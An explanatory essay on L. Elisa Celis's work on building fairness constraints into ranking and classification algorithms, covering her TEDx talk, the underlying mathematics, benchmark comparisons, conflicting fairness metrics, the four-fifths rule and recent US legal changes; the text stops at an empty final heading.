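# L. Elisa Celis's argument for building fairness constraints into algorithms

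## What does Celis propose, and what does she reject?

L. Elisa Celis is a computer scientist at Yale University who studies how algorithms pick up social biases and how people can limit them. Her main proposal is to write fairness into an algorithm as an explicit constraint on its output, such as a minimum number of women on the first page of an image search. The algorithm then does its usual job as well as it can within that constraint. Celis has worked on the idea since 2016, nearly always with co-authors, most often Nisheeth Vishnoi.

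### Rankings, classifiers and constraints

Most of her work concerns two kinds of algorithm. A ranking algorithm selects a few items from a large pool, such as web pages or photographs, and puts them in order. It starts with a value for each item in each position and looks for the order with the highest total. A classifier makes a yes-or-no prediction about one case at a time, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend. Developers train it on past cases and usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. Total value and accuracy are both objectives, the quantities that an algorithm maximises or minimises.

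Neither objective takes groups of people into account, so an algorithm can score highly on either and still produce very unequal results. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out that historical bias in the training data can lead a classifier to disadvantage a group even if it never receives anyone's race or gender. Other details, such as an address, can stand in for them. Kay, Matuszek and Munson similarly observe in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* that a search engine that faithfully indexes biased material will return biased results, even if its designers have no prejudice.

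Suppose a company has twenty applicants, ten men and ten women, and time to interview six. Its software scores the applicants and picks the top six, five men and one woman. Gender is the protected attribute here, meaning the characteristic used to group people when measuring fairness. Half of the men and a tenth of the women get an interview, and these shares are the groups' statistical rates. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.2. This ratio is a fairness metric, a number that compares how the algorithm treats different groups.

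Now the company adds a fairness constraint that at least three of the six must be women. The software drops the two lowest-scoring men on its list (84 and 82 points) and adds the two highest-scoring women it had left out (79 and 77). The metric rises from 0.2 to 1, which is known as statistical parity, and the total score falls by ten points. This is optimisation under a constraint, in which the software still looks for the highest total, but only among lists that meet the constraint.

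### The TEDxProvidence talk

Celis put her case to a general audience in *Should you trust what AI says?*, a talk of under ten minutes at TEDxProvidence. The event took place on 5 October 2019, according to the venue's announcement, The VETS's *TEDxProvidence 2019* (2019). Celis argues that people often use AI "under a lie of objectivity". She says data is not truth, because people decide what to collect, how to design the algorithm and where to use it. She adds that the rest of us rarely ask who makes those decisions or who benefits.

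Her first example is a Google image search for "CEO". She says women made up just 11% of the images but more than 25% of actual CEOs. (She actually said "more than 25% of women are CEOs", an obvious slip.) University of Washington (2015) supports both figures. In its account of the study by Kay and colleagues, women were 11% of the people in the top 100 images and 27% of American CEOs. The searches date from July 2013 and the labour statistics from 2012, so the figures were six years old when Celis used them.

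She is wrong to add that the same was true of every profession in the study. CEO is one of the extreme cases, and for nearly half of the 45 occupations, the share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the real one. Images of telemarketers overrepresented women, who made up 64% of the images and 50% of the job. Kay and colleagues report that the images generally exaggerated stereotypes slightly and also slightly underrepresented women, so an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% in its images.

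The same study does support her worry about leaving the matter to search engines. Participants preferred images that matched the stereotype of an occupation, even after the researchers controlled for differences in the images, so an engine that learns from what users like may well learn the stereotype too. Manipulated results also shifted people's estimates of how many women work in a field, but the effect was small, about 7% on average, and the researchers did not test whether it lasts. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Online images amplify gender bias* that the rise of images online significantly worsens gender bias. The problem Celis describes is real, though less uniform than she told her audience.

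Celis moves from images to hiring, which she treats as the same kind of problem, choosing a few from many. She says that an employer who has 100 male and 100 female candidates and hires ten of the men had better have a very good legal reason for not hiring at least eight of the women. Hiring eight would make the women's rate 8%, which is 80% of the men's 10% rate and the minimum under the rule. Celis says one can ask AI to follow the same rule, and that "it's just a matter of tweaking the system".

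"Tweaking" makes it sound easier than her own research suggests. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi had already proved in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (2017) that when items can have three or more attributes, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any ranking satisfies the limits, so no known method is fast in every case. Fast exact methods do exist for a single attribute that splits people into separate groups, as in the hiring example.

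In the second half of the talk, Celis discusses problems that such methods don't solve. She describes a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched members of Congress to mugshots. Members of colour, about 20% of Congress by her figure, were more than twice as likely to be among the false matches. She praises San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville for barring their governments from using the technology, and credits public pressure when companies withdraw faulty products. She says that "having that technical solution is not enough" and that people need to move on to "systems of justice".

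These two remarks conflict less than they may seem to. The "tweaking" remark is about whether an algorithm can meet a given rule. The warning is about two questions that no fairness constraint settles: who makes anyone adopt the rule, and whether a police force should have the system at all.

### What she rejects

Celis first rejects the idea that an algorithm should be left alone because it is neutral. In the talk, she calls such systems "pseudo-objective" and says they lend legitimacy to oppression. The classification paper makes a similar argument in more measured terms and also addresses the common remedy of hiding the protected attribute. Hiding it prevents the classifier from treating two otherwise identical people differently, but doesn't remove bias that reaches the classifier through the rest of the data.

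Celis also criticizes the practice of re-weighting scores in the hope that diversity will follow. Designers of search engines often give an item extra value if it differs from the items above it, and then rank as before. Celis and her colleagues note that all major search engines diversify their results in some way, but that certain image searches still return people who look almost entirely alike. They also cite a 2009 proof that no single diversification function can satisfy a set of natural requirements. Their main objection is that re-weighting cannot correct the imbalance if the items from one group have much higher values than the rest.

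Taken literally, that objection is too strong. In the interview example, a bonus of two points for every woman changes nothing, a bonus of four lets in one more woman, and a bonus of eight lets in both. Some bonus will usually work, but the right size depends on the gap in scores, which differs from one vacancy or search to the next, so nobody can tell from the size of the bonus alone how many women will end up on the list. A constraint fixes the number of women directly and lets the number of points given up vary. This seems to me the better form of the objection, and it is enough to justify the constraint where people care about the composition of the list.

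Her third complaint is that researchers build a separate method for each definition of fairness, often without a provable guarantee. By 2018 they had one algorithm for equal statistical rates, another for equal error rates, and so on. A provable guarantee is a theorem that bounds, under stated assumptions, how far the output can fall short of the best allowed solution or break the constraints. Celis and colleagues suggest that many of these algorithms lacked one because the underlying problems are often non-convex. In a non-convex problem, a solver can stop at an answer that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

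Some definitions had no method, including parity in the false discovery rate, which is the share of a group's positive predictions that are wrong. The paper's example is a classifier that predicts heart conditions. A false alarm can send a healthy person for unnecessary treatment, so one would not want false alarms to make up a much larger share of the positive results for women than for men. Earlier researchers had left parity in this rate as an open problem. Celis and her co-authors offer a single framework that covers it along with the more familiar metrics, and say that to their knowledge it is the first to do so with a guarantee.

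The complaint does not apply to every earlier method, since the same paper credits several with guarantees for equal statistical rates or equal error rates. The paper therefore mostly adds breadth. Celis also does not object to repairing the data before training, and her group has published a tool for that too.

### Constraints as an input

Celis and her co-authors let the user of the algorithm set the fairness constraints, rather than replacing the definitions of fairness they find too narrow with a better one. They write in the ranking paper that fairness can mean different things in different contexts, and so "we take the constraints as input". The user supplies these along with the items to be ranked and their values. In the paper's example, the items are photographs of computer scientists, each with a gender, an ethnicity and an age. For each attribute and each position in the ranking,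 the user can set a minimum and a maximum number of people with that attribute who may appear at or above that position.

Limits at every position matter because people look mostly at the top results. For the CEO search, a user could ask for at least 27 women among the first 100 images, which matches the labour statistics, and at least two among the first ten, so that the 27 do not all appear at the bottom. Another user could ask for 50 and five. In her talk, Celis speaks of going from the stereotype to the reality, and then from the reality to the one "we want our world to be". The algorithm handles these two targets in the same way, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose one over the other.

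One result from a later study of search engines fits Celis's view that an algorithm does better with an explicit target than with a general aim of variety, although the study's methods were not hers. In 2022 a different team at the University of Washington found that Google's image results for "CEO" had come to match the real proportion of women, but that a search for "CEO United States" returned fewer women. Chirag Shah, the senior author, compared fixing one search term at a time to a game of "whack-a-mole". The team tried three ways of reordering the images, and all three reduced the bias where it was large. Where the bias was small, only the method that used actual employment statistics reduced it.

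The programme applied the same approach to one problem after another. Celis, Amit Deshpande, Tarun Kathuria and Vishnoi began with *How to be Fair and Diverse?* (2016), a workshop paper on choosing a small sample to represent a large collection of data. Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018) developed this work in *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* and found that adding fairness constraints reduced the diversity of their samples only slightly. Work on ranking and personalised feeds appeared in 2017, on electing committees and classification in 2018, and on advertising auctions in 2019. A+ Alliance, which had Celis and Vishnoi on its advisory board, reports in a notice titled *Controlling Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that the voting method has been used in Swiss elections and that IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit includes the classifier.

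### Her work since then

Celis wrote the ranking and classification papers while at EPFL in Switzerland. At Yale she co-founded the Computation and Society Initiative, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Design is Human's *Elisa Celis, Assistant Professor of Statistics & Data Science, Yale University* (2021). Her 2025 papers still list Yale as her affiliation and cover a wider range of topics. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) models when generative AI complements a worker's skills instead of replacing them.

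Another 2025 paper, *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* by Celis, Huang and colleagues, bears directly on the claim of neutrality. It models an institution that selects purely on merit and ignores group membership. Candidates come from two groups with the same initial ability, but one group expects less from being selected, perhaps because its members earn less in the same job. Each candidate weighs the effort of competing against the expected reward. When there are many candidates, the same threshold applies to everybody. Those who value the place above that threshold make just enough effort to get in, and the others make none.

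In the model, small differences in expectation produce large differences in outcome. With two groups of equal size and one place for every ten candidates, nobody from the second group is selected if it values a place 20% less. For its selection rate to reach 80% of the first group's, either the difference in value has to shrink to about 2.4%, or the institution has to admit half of all candidates with the difference still at 20%. These figures depend on a convenient assumption about how valuations spread within each group, and the authors describe the model as static, covering one stage of a longer cycle.

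The paper keeps the 80% floor from the hiring example, but as a target for the whole process. It proposes to reach that target by changing the number of places and the value that the disadvantaged group can expect from a place, rather than by adjusting the selection algorithm. To raise that value, it suggests measures such as flexible work and affordable childcare.

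## How is a fairness constraint built into an algorithm?

Most of Celis's papers change how the algorithm fills places without changing the number of places. The constraint limits a number of items in a ranking and a rate in a classifier. The mathematics and the strength of the guarantees differ between the two.

### Limits in a ranking

In the ranking paper by Celis and colleagues, $W_{ij}$ is the value of item $i$ in position $j$. The user sets $L_{k\ell}$ and $U_{k\ell}$, the smallest and largest number of items from group $\ell$ allowed in the top $k$ positions.

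Suppose an image search has four places to fill and six photographs to choose from. The photographs of four men have relevance scores of 10, 9, 8 and 7, and those of two women have scores of 6 and 5. People look less at lower places, so the search engine multiplies each score by a weight of 1 for the first place and about 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431 for the second, third and fourth. A photograph with a score of 9 is worth 5.68 in second place.

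| Limits | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | man, 10 | man, 9 | man, 8 | man, 7 | 22.69 |
| At most two men in the top four | man, 10 | man, 9 | woman, 6 | woman, 5 | 20.83 |
| Also at most one man in the top two | man, 10 | woman, 6 | man, 9 | woman, 5 | 20.44 |

The first limit reduces the total value by about 8%, and adding the second brings the loss to 10%. The second limit keeps the same four people on the page and only changes their order; without it, both women are at the bottom.

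A simple greedy method finds all three rankings. It fills the places from the top down, each time taking the most valuable remaining item that breaks no limit. Celis and her co-authors prove that this always gives the best ranking if each item belongs to only one group and all the limits are upper limits. The proof also assumes that a better item gains at least as much as a worse one from moving up, which is true of the weights above. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the input, so the method is fast enough for very large collections.

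Upper limits are enough for two groups, because "at most two men in the top four" means the same as "at least two women". With three or more groups, a minimum for one group can't be restated as a maximum for another. Celis and her co-authors have an exact method for that case too, but its running time grows with the square of the number of places.

### When people belong to several groups

Let Δ be the largest number of attributes any item has. For the photographs of computer scientists, Δ = 3, the value at which the NP-hardness mentioned earlier begins. The authors left the case Δ = 2 open.

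They offer an exact algorithm that is still fast if there are few distinct combinations of attributes. Two genders and two ethnic groups make four combinations, and there are about 4.6 million ways to divide up to 100 places among them, which a computer can handle. With thirty combinations, there are more than $10^{29}$ ways.

For larger problems, they have a linear-time algorithm that finds a ranking with at least 1/(Δ+2) of the best possible value, or a fifth when Δ = 3. It goes through every pairing of an item with a place, from most to least valuable, and accepts each one that breaks no limit. Accepting a pairing can rule out at most Δ+2 pairings from the best ranking: one with the same item, one with the same place, and one for each of the item's attributes. None of these is worth more than the accepted pairing, so the accepted pairings together have at least 1/(Δ+2) of the best ranking's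 value.

This first pass can leave some places empty. A second pass fills them but restarts the count for each limit, so the final ranking may contain twice as many items from a group as the user allowed. A cap of 50 men in the top 100 could let in 100 men. The authors admit that if a cap is about half the places or more, the doubling "effectively erases all the constraints". They expect real rankings to do better, because the doubling comes from valuable items with many attributes, which they think are unlikely in practice. The theorem also requires plenty of eligible items for every place and covers only upper limits, so a company with a legal minimum to meet could not rely on it.

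The worst case may not matter much for problems of ordinary size. In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) write the problem as an integer program, a standard format for yes-or-no choices. They report that ordinary software solves reasonably large cases very quickly.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that overlapping limits can exclude the best candidates from some groups but not others. In their example, a committee of four needs two men, two women and at least one White, one Black and one Asian member. The valid committee with the highest total score includes the two best men, who are both White, but leaves out the two best women, who scored 96 and 95, in favor of women who scored 90 and 86. Another valid committee includes the best woman and a Black man with the joint highest score among Black candidates, and its total is only one point lower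 (372 instead of 373). The researchers therefore add further constraints that spread this kind of loss more evenly across groups.

### Changing the scoring formula

The ranking paper takes the scores as given, so two people with the same score can have different chances of a place. The authors accept this for web pages but say that ranking people may require further thought.

Recent work on top-k selection (choosing the k candidates with the highest scores) avoids the problem by changing the scoring formula for everyone. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) presents practical algorithms for large datasets with one protected group, and Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, extended them to several groups. Cai imagines a college that gives equal weight to grades and SAT scores, and wants at least 40% of its 500 places to go to women and 10% to Black applicants.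 Equal weights produce only 30% and 6%, but weights of 0.6 for grades and 0.4 for the SAT meet both targets.

One motive is legal, since a limit imposed after scoring may amount to a different selection criterion for each group. The drawback is that there may be no formula that meets the college's targets and that the college finds acceptable. Computation is also still difficult when groups overlap. Cai proves that with many groups, ties between candidates make it NP-hard even to check whether a given formula can produce a valid selection, though the check is fast with a few groups and a small k.

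### Limits in a classifier

The classification paper by Celis and colleagues puts the limits on rates. Let $f$ be the classifier's prediction, $Y$ the true outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no) and $q_i(f)$ the rate of interest in group $i$, such as its statistical rate. The algorithm has to solve this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \Pr[f \neq Y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i \leq q_i(f) \leq u_i \text{ for every group } i.$$

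If the limits are 0.4 and 0.5 for every group, then the lowest rate is at least 80% of the highest.

Without limits, the most accurate classifier says yes to a person with details $x$ whenever a positive outcome is more likely than not, so when $\Pr[Y=1 \mid x] - 0.5 > 0$. To bring in the limits, the authors first turn them into prices. Each group gets a number $\lambda_i$, its Lagrange multiplier, and the algorithm minimises $\Pr[f \neq Y] - 2\sum_i \lambda_i q_i(f)$ instead. A positive $\lambda_i$ rewards a higher rate in group $i$, and a negative one penalises it. (The 2 only makes the next formula tidier.)

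Both parts of this expression are sums over people, so the algorithm can consider each person separately. It should say yes to someone exactly when

$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid x] - 0.5 + \sum_i \lambda_i \psi_i(x) > 0.$$

For the statistical rate, $\psi_i(x)$ is the probability that someone with details $x$ belongs to group $i$, divided by that group's share of the population. The authors prove that some set of multipliers gives the most accurate classifier within the fairness limits. They also prove that finding these multipliers is a convex problem, so any locally optimal solution the solver finds is also the best one overall.

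For example, a lender might have two equally large groups of applicants, A and B, with multipliers of −0.05 for A and 0.05 for B. For an applicant from B, $\psi_B$ is 2 and $\psi_A$ is 0. The correction is 0.1, which lowers the required chance of repaying from 50% to 40%. An applicant from A needs a 60% chance. If the lender doesn't know the applicant's group, but other details suggest an 80% chance of belonging to B, the cut-off is 44%. The lender can therefore use the method without asking applicants which group they belong to, although the developers need group data to calculate the correction.

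The same method works for a fixed limit on the false discovery rate, which is a group's false alarms divided by all its positive predictions. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on the classifier, but multiplying both sides of the limit by the denominator removes the fraction. For example, if at most 20% of positive predictions may be wrong, false alarms must not exceed 0.2 times the number of positive predictions. Both sides are now sums over people, so the constraint is linear.

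This trick doesn't work when a constraint compares groups directly, such as "the lowest rate must be at least 80% of the highest", because neither rate is known in advance. Instead, the algorithm tries a series of ranges for the rates. With a tolerance of 0.01, it solves 80 problems, first with every group's rate between 0 and 0.0125, then between 0.01 and 0.025, and so on. It keeps the most accurate result. Handling two metrics at once roughly squares the number of problems.

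All of this assumes that the algorithm has the true probabilities. In practice it estimates them from past cases, and the guarantee weakens as the estimate gets worse. The classifier's error can rise by up to twice the total variation distance, which is the largest mistake in the estimated probability of any event. A distance of 0.03 can raise the error rate by up to six percentage points.

The fairness guarantee is also weaker. If the estimated group rates can be off by 0.05, the lowest rate can miss its target by 0.11, which is twice that error plus the tolerance. With a highest rate of 50%, the lowest could be 29% instead of 40%, so a classifier built to meet the 80% rule could reach only 58%. The theorem also compares the result with the best classifier under a stricter limit than the user asked for, which makes the benchmark easier to match.

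### Constraints and later corrections

Researchers usually classify fairness methods by whether they change the data before training, the training itself, or the finished model's decisions (post-processing). Many regard training under constraints as the best approach. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes it as typically giving the best trade-off between usefulness and fairness, and *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that it had better trade-off curves than the paper's own method for adjusting data.

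Celis's classifier doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The classification paper treats shifting a finished model's decision boundary as a separate approach, yet its own algorithm estimates probabilities without regard to fairness and then shifts the cut-off for a "yes". Good results for post-processing are therefore not evidence against her method.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from the US census, to predict things like income and employment. They combined four ordinary kinds of model with five fairness methods and measured how far error rates differed between racial groups. Earlier comparisons had often used different underlying models for different methods. They had also required exact equality from post-processing but only approximate equality from the other methods.

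Cruz and Hardt removed both differences. They first reset every model's cut-offs for maximum accuracy, ignoring fairness, a step they call "unprocessing". They then took the most accurate model and gave it a separate cut-off for each group, at every level of strictness. In all their tests, this model matched or beat every other one within the margin of error. The fairness methods still had some use, since one of them produced the most accurate underlying model on three of the five census tasks. This may be partly because some of these methods use much more computing time.

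In theory, if a model's probability estimates are nearly perfect, choosing the right cut-offs is close to the best anyone can do, which helps to explain the result. Cruz and Hardt suggest that good models produce such estimates on tables of data, but they did not test images or text. For medical images, *OxonFair* (2024) cites a benchmark in which training under fairness constraints did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

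Cruz and Hardt cite Celis's algorithm but did not test it. The closest method in their study was exponentiated gradient, which also uses Lagrange multipliers but cannot handle the false discovery rate.

Separate cut-offs also have drawbacks. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) discuss them in *ABCFair*, a later benchmark of ten methods that includes Cruz and Hardt's. Such a method needs to know everyone's group at the time of the decision, which they point out is often infeasible. It also produces yes-or-no decisions, while a person making the final choice may prefer a score. In their overview, Cruz and Hardt's tool supports limits on selection rates and error rates but not on the false discovery rate.

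Cut-offs can also widen the gap between groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a common tool for setting them in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it was large, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases that were already nearly fair. The five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either left out very small groups or set the cut-offs on data not used to train the model. The study did not include training under constraints, so it does not show which approach is better.

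If an organisation wants equal error rates, works with tabular data and knows everyone's group, it has little reason to retrain its model under constraints. The case for Celis's method is strongest when a person's group is unknown at the time of the decision, or when false discoveries matter most.

### Correcting the data first

*Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2019) describes the group's tool for repairing data. Suppose 60 of 100 men in a dataset have a positive outcome, but only 30 of 100 women do. The method first weights the records differently. A positive record counts 1.5 times for a man and three times for a woman, and a negative record counts 2.75 times for a man and about 1.57 times for a woman. Both groups then have a positive rate of 45%. The user can also set a weaker target, such as a ratio of 80% between the two rates.

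Next, the method looks for a probability distribution that is close to these weights and has the averages the user wants, such as equal numbers of men and women. It then draws artificial records from this distribution. With 40 yes-or-no attributes there are about a trillion possible records, but the calculation solves for only 40 unknown numbers.

The theorems guarantee that the new data meet the target, but the evidence for classifiers trained on these data is experimental. Celis keeps the explicit target and the proof from one stage to the next.

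### When group labels are wrong

To set any of these constraints, developers need to know who belongs to which group, but records are often wrong or missing. Analysts sometimes have to guess people's race from their surname and address. Such errors can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups have 500 people each, and a classifier selects 20% of the first and 60% of the second. If the records put 30% of the first group in the second, and 10% of the second in the first, the rates appear to be 25% and 50%, and the ratio between them appears to be 0.5 when it is really 0.33.

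Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, assume that such errors are random and that their frequency is known. They can then calculate the true rates from 25% and 50%, and the algorithm places its constraint on the true rates. With enough data, the classifier very probably fits the data at least as well as the best fair classifier and misses the fairness target by no more than a small tolerance. It can miss by more if the assumed error frequencies are wrong. For two groups and the statistical rate, they show that the extra shortfall is at most proportional to the mistake in those frequencies.

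People may misreport their group on purpose, so errors in group labels are not always random. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) allow an adversary to see all the data and change any fraction η of the group labels. Their classifier's accuracy stays within 2η of the best fair classifier's, so if 2% of the labels are false, it is at most four percentage points less accurate. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than η.

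The fairness shortfall is at most a constant times η/λ, where η is the share of labels that may be false. For the statistical rate, λ is a lower bound on the share of the population that both belongs to a given group and gets a yes from the best fair classifier. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups. If that share is 2% for some group and 2% of the labels may be false, an adversary could relabel everyone in that share, and the guarantee would no longer ensure any fairness.

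## Who chooses the fairness metric, and what does meeting it cost?

Every guarantee so far assumes that someone has picked a fairness metric and decided how strictly to apply it. In the classification paper, Celis and colleagues leave both decisions to the user. They list eleven rates that the algorithm can bring closer together across groups, and suggest different ones for different uses. When police stop pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon, for example, it makes sense to compare how often the suspicion proves right for each race.

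The user also sets τ, the smallest acceptable ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest (0.8 in the earlier examples, or 1 for equal rates).

### Metrics that conflict

A user can't simply ask for equality on every metric. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay a loan. The lender's classifier approves 80% of those who would repay in each group, and 20% of its approvals in each group go to people who wouldn't.

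| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 60 (48 repay, 12 default) | 30 (24 repay, 6 default) |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 30% | 9% |
| Statistical rate | 60% | 30% |

The classifier treats the groups alike on two metrics and very differently on two others. If the lender approves 60 people from group B to equalise the statistical rates, at least 30 of them will default, because only 30 people in the group would repay. The false discovery rate in group B then rises to at least 50%.

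A better classifier would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect, and even then the two groups' statistical rates would differ. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when two groups have different base rates (here 60% and 30%), an imperfect classifier with equal false discovery rates cannot also have equal error rates among both good and bad borrowers. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. Lecture notes by de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give an informal version: scores that match the true probabilities give equal error rates only if the base rates are equal or the outcomes are perfectly predictable.

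The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, but only 23.5% of the white ones. The tool's developer instead measured the share of defendants with high-risk scores who did reoffend and found it was similar for both races, which can be true at the same time as ProPublica's finding.

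Celis and her co-authors cite these results as a reason to allow τ below 1. This makes some compromises possible, but they still leave some people worse off. For example, the lender could approve 35 people in group A instead of 60, and 28 of the 35 would repay. The false discovery rate would stay at 20% in both groups and the ratio of statistical rates would rise from 0.5 to 0.86, but 20 people in group A who would have repaid would no longer get a loan.

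Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness without agreeing on one, and de Raaij thinks this slows the adoption of fair algorithms. Celis's framework lets people build a system before the experts agree, but it leaves the hardest moral decision to whoever sets the parameters. That is often the company whose conduct is in question, and it can choose a metric on which it already does well.

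The best reply is that somebody makes this decision anyway, and an explicit parameter at least lets others see it and object. If a bank states that it uses the statistical rate with τ = 0.8, an applicant or a regulator can ask why it didn't choose 0.9. In *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, Keswani and Celis call for documentation that outsiders can audit, and for disadvantaged groups to help frame and assess these measures. But the reply works only if the bank publishes its settings, which the algorithm cannot force it to do.

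### The four-fifths rule

American employment law already sets a threshold, the four-fifths rule, which is the 80% minimum in the hiring example from Celis's talk. An employer that falls below it should show a "business necessity" for the difference. The rule corresponds to τ = 0.8 for the statistical rate.

The match is imperfect because the legal rule calls for a justification and the algorithm allows none. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) object to equating the rule with disparate impact law, which covers practices that harm a group even unintentionally. They argue that popular fairness software has increased the potential for harm by building in the rule without its legal nuances.

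The rule has also lost much of its official support. President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) hiring guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office objected that the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". Its approach would let employers defend a practice by showing that it is merely rational or helpful for a valid business purpose.

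Other agencies have taken similar steps. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

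The Civil Rights Act itself is still in force. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate-impact provisions cover hiring by AI. An employer that ignores the 80% figure therefore still takes a legal risk, though a federal agency is now less likely to pursue a case.

An employer that enforces the figure takes a different risk, because using a person's group to make a decision can amount to unequal treatment, as Celis and colleagues acknowledge. One version of their classifier doesn't use a person's group as an input, but its correction still depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group. A court that objects to race-based decisions might well object to this too.

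Keswani and Celis (2024) ask which legal principle should guide the design of fair classifiers, setting aside whether a design is legal. The anti-classification principle holds that decisions should not depend on protected attributes, while the anti-subordination principle holds that decisions should help dismantle existing hierarchies, even if that means using those attributes. They prefer anti-subordination and argue that most fair classifiers follow anti-classification. They put Celis's own classifier in that group because they count equal outcomes across groups as a form of neutrality. Other researchers use "anti-classification" more narrowly, for decisions that ignore protected attributes and close substitutes for them.

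Their preference affects which numbers a user should choose. For image searches, they say the real share of women in a job should not limit the share in the results, since over-representation can counter old stereotypes. In some cases, they would select members of a disadvantaged group at a higher rate than others because those members find it harder to improve their chances. For predictive policing, they question whether anyone should use the tool at all. They admit that fully satisfying the principle is an open problem.

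This goes well beyond the 2017 ranking paper, which took the constraints as given. It also puts Celis in direct conflict with the Justice Department, which treats pressure towards proportional outcomes as a constitutional defect.

### The cost on income data

Celis and her co-authors tested their classifier in 2018 on the Adult dataset, which holds census records for 45,222 Americans. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained on 70% of the records, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table shows the classifiers they report for constraints of about 0.8.

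| Constraint on | Accuracy | Ratio of statistical rates | Ratio of false discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Statistical rate | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| False discovery rate | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Constraining the false discovery rate barely reduced accuracy because the unconstrained classifier already had a ratio of 0.84. A company could have chosen this metric, set τ at 0.8 and kept its classifier unchanged, even though the classifier selected women at a third of the rate for men.

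Constraining the statistical rate lowered accuracy by six percentage points. About 75% of the people in the dataset earned $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicts "low income" would score 0.75. The unconstrained classifier beats this by eight points, and the constrained one by only two. Part of the loss comes from the implementation. A rival method in the same test reached an accuracy of 0.79 with a ratio of 0.83, and the authors blame their very simple model of the data, which they expected to improve with tuning.

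With both constraints, accuracy fell to 0.44, far below the 0.75 for always predicting "low income". The authors attribute this to the difficulty of combining accuracy with several metrics, and cite Chouldechova and Kleinberg. The constraints probably pushed the classifier towards the useless solution of predicting "high income" for everybody. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, so a program that did this would be wrong about 69% of the men and 89% of the women. Its statistical rates would be equal for both groups, and the ratio of its false discovery rates would be 0.78. It would do better on both metrics than the classifier in the table, but its accuracy would be only 0.25.

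The abstract says that the loss in accuracy is "often small". This fits the false discovery rate result on Adult but fits the other two results on that dataset poorly. It also fits the result on a German credit dataset of about 1,000 people, where the ratio of false discovery rates reached 0.99 with an accuracy that the authors call indistinguishable from that of other methods.

An appendix to the paper explains that, in theory, the loss in accuracy comes entirely from the people whose prediction changes. Each of them adds expected errors equal to twice the distance between their probability of a positive outcome and 50%. If the constraint leads a lender to approve someone it would otherwise reject, and that person has a 45% chance of repaying, the chance of a mistake rises from 45% to 55%, which adds 0.1 expected errors. If one applicant in ten is in this position, accuracy falls by one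 percentage point. A constraint therefore reduces accuracy more per changed decision when it overrules confident predictions than when it changes close ones.

On the COMPAS data, the classifier fell short on fairness as well as accuracy. Its ratio of false discovery rates never got much above 0.80, whereas a post-processing method with separate cut-offs for each group reached 0.98. Celis and her co-authors believe that the bell-shaped distribution they assumed was a poor fit for these data. This explanation is plausible, because their theorem predicts a fairness shortfall when the estimated probabilities are wrong. A user who asks for a ratio of 0.9 may therefore not get it.

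These 2018 results used a deliberately simple model, so they are weak evidence of how much a constraint would reduce a modern model's performance. Keswani and Celis cite later work in which reducing disparities lowered accuracy very little in many real applications.

### When the scores are wrong

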